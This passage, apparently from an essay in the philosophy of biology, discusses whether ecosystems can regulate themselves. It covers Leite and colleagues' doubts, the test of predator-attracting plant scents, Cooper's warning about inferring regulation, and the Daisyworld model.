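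Leite and colleagues doubt that an ecosystem could maintain a separate part for control. A cell can set aside material for control because cells that do so survive better, but ecosystems don't compete and reproduce in any generally accepted sense. Leite and colleagues suggest one possible exception, the scent that some plants release when insects chew them, which attracts predators that eat the insects. We could test the response to a false input by releasing the scent from an undamaged plant. If predators came, they would be responding to the scent and not to the insects. We would also have to show that their arrival normally reduces the damage that triggers the scent.

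Leite and colleagues repeat the philosopher Gregory Cooper's warning that ecologists studying real ecosystems have sometimes concluded that something was regulating a population when they had only seen it return to its earlier size. Daisyworld shows only that plants could steady a planet's temperature without planning to, so it doesn't remove this difficulty. Whether life on Earth does so depends on how real organisms and the climate affect each other.

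The model itself is a fairly clear case. Its daisies correct errors in their own temperature, which keeps the planet's temperature within a narrow range, but this effect is not why the daisies are there. Black daisies spread under a dim sun because dark ground is warm enough for them to grow, and they would spread just as readily if the planet were so large that their colour made no difference to its climate.
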